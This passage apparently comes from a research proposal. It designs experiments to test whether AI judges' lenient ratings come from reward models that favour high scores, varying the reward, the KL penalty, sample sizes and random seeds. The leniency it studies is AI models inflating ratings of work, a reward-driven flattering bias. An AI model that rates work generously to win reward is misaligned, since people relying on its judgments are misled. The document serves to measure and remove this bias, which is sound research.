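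Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, but their method can't detect leniency as it stands. It subtracts a model's answers to neutral prompts from its answers to prompts with a biasing element, so a judge that rates everything a point too high would show zero bias. The datasets were for supervised fine-tuning and involved no reward model.

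To test what causes leniency, a researcher could take SFT models built on two different base models and train one copy of each on comparisons that favour generous ratings and another on comparisons that favour accurate ones. If the ratings followed the comparisons with both base models, the preference data would be the main cause. If generous comparisons raised ratings with only one of them, the effect would also depend on pretraining.

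Reward models need the same treatment. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models with the same preference data and found that they inherited different values. A preference for high ratings could likewise come from a reward model's pretraining, even if the human comparisons didn't favour high ratings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model. This wouldn't distort the nine-review test, because the copies being compared share the same text, but it could affect training.

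### Changing only the reward

The strongest experiment would train copies of one SFT model against three rewards: the original, one with its preference for high numbers removed, and one with that preference reversed. For each reward, some training runs would include requests to rate work and others wouldn't, which makes six conditions plus the extra-SFT control. Leng and colleagues' experiment with stated confidence has a similar design but lacks a reversed reward.

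The simplest way to change the preference is to have a program read the rating s in each response and subtract part of its reward:

new reward = original reward − k × H × s

Setting k to 0 keeps the original reward, 1 removes the preference, and 2 reverses it. None of these settings changes the reward for accuracy. In the example from the grid, the rating with the highest reward would be one point above the deserved score when k is 0, equal to it when k is 1, and one point below it when k is 2. The researcher should rerun the nine-review test on each reward before training.

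Retraining the reward model is another option, but it could change more than the preference for high numbers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that uses rewritten answers to teach a reward model which attributes matter for quality and which to ignore. A language model produces the rewritten answers, and according to the paper, they only approximate changing one attribute at a time.

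After training, all the models would rate the same works by third parties, using rubrics that didn't appear in training. The possible results point to different routes:

| Change in ratings, beyond the extra-SFT control | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| With rating requests, they rise under the original reward, stay level without the preference, and fall when it is reversed | Direct route: the reward for the number changes the ratings |
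| With rating requests, they rise equally under all three rewards | Something else in the rewarded judgments, such as warm wording, raises the ratings |
| Without rating requests, they rise equally under all three rewards | Indirect route: training on other prompts carries over to ratings |
| Without rating requests, they rise only under the original reward | Ratings that appear unprompted in other responses matter, or the change to the reward affected more than the number |
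| They don't rise in any condition | This reward doesn't cause leniency in this model |

Without rating requests, few training responses contain a rating, so the three rewards would be almost identical, and differences between the models trained on them would mostly reflect chance. The test of the indirect route therefore needs a further condition that removes the reward for praise, perhaps with a penalty like the one Papadatos and Freedman used for sycophancy. If ratings rose under the original reward but not in this condition, praise in ordinary conversation would be the likely cause.

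The rating requests should also vary in wording. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama with confidence prompts and the original reward model, it scored 7.81 on a general conversation benchmark, compared with 8.00 after ordinary PPO. They suspect repeating the same confidence instruction made the training prompts less diverse. In further tests, the score tended to fall as the share of repeated instructions grew.

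Ivison and colleagues have released models that allow a rougher version of the experiment. They trained DPO versions of one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, on 14 preference datasets and PPO versions against several reward models. A researcher could run the nine-review test on the reward models and check whether those with a stronger preference for high ratings produced more lenient judges. Comparing models trained on human preference data with those trained on synthetic data might also show whether human choices contribute to the leniency. The datasets differ in size and prompts, though, so the results would be only suggestive.

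### Varying the strength of training

If the reward for high numbers causes the rise, ratings should rise further when the KL penalty is weaker. In the earlier example with scores from 5 to 9, the average should rise by these amounts:

| KL coefficient β | Rise in average rating |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.84 |

Ratings should fall by the same amounts if the preference is reversed, and stay level if it is removed. If ratings rose in all three conditions as β fell, the cause would have to be either sharpening or something the rewards share. These predictions assume that training reaches the best policy, which a short run may not do, so the researcher should also record how far each model has moved from its starting point.

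A weaker penalty can damage other abilities. When Ivison and colleagues lowered the penalty coefficient β, AlpacaEval 2 results were best at the lowest value, but with their 13-billion-parameter reward model, average performance across all benchmarks dropped sharply. The test of ratings should therefore include the correlation with human scores, to show whether a model has become more generous or just a worse judge.

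### How many works and how many training runs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise of 0.3 points in a model's offset. If the change in rating varies between works with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the required number of works is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.2 / 0.3)² ≈ 126

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise of 0.15 would take about four times as many works. The calculation omits human scores because they cancel out of the change.

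The 126 works can show that one trained model rates higher than its predecessor, but not that repeating the training would have the same effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single run for some measurements of one model, but not for claims about what a training method changes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs that differed only in their random seed produced about twice as much variance as the usual sampling error.

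Even with five runs per group, a difference in average results can come from the random seeds alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran the same algorithm ten times on a simulated movement task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Fine-tuning results can vary much less between seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared models before and after DPO with five seeds, and one quality score rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds.

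Nobody knows how much leniency varies between runs, so a pilot study would have to measure it. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, detecting a difference of 0.3 between two rewards would take about eight runs with each, even if the models rated thousands of works. Comparing the original reward with the reversed one should roughly double the difference, so about three runs with each would be enough.

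The experiment would need 18 preference-training runs, three in each of the six conditions, not counting any tests of β or praise. Ivison and colleagues' standard PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter model took 60 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Generating responses in larger batches cut this to 12 hours and lowered average performance from 61.7 to 61.1. At that speed, 18 runs would take nine days if run one after another. Smaller models need far less hardware. Leng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four A100 GPUs.
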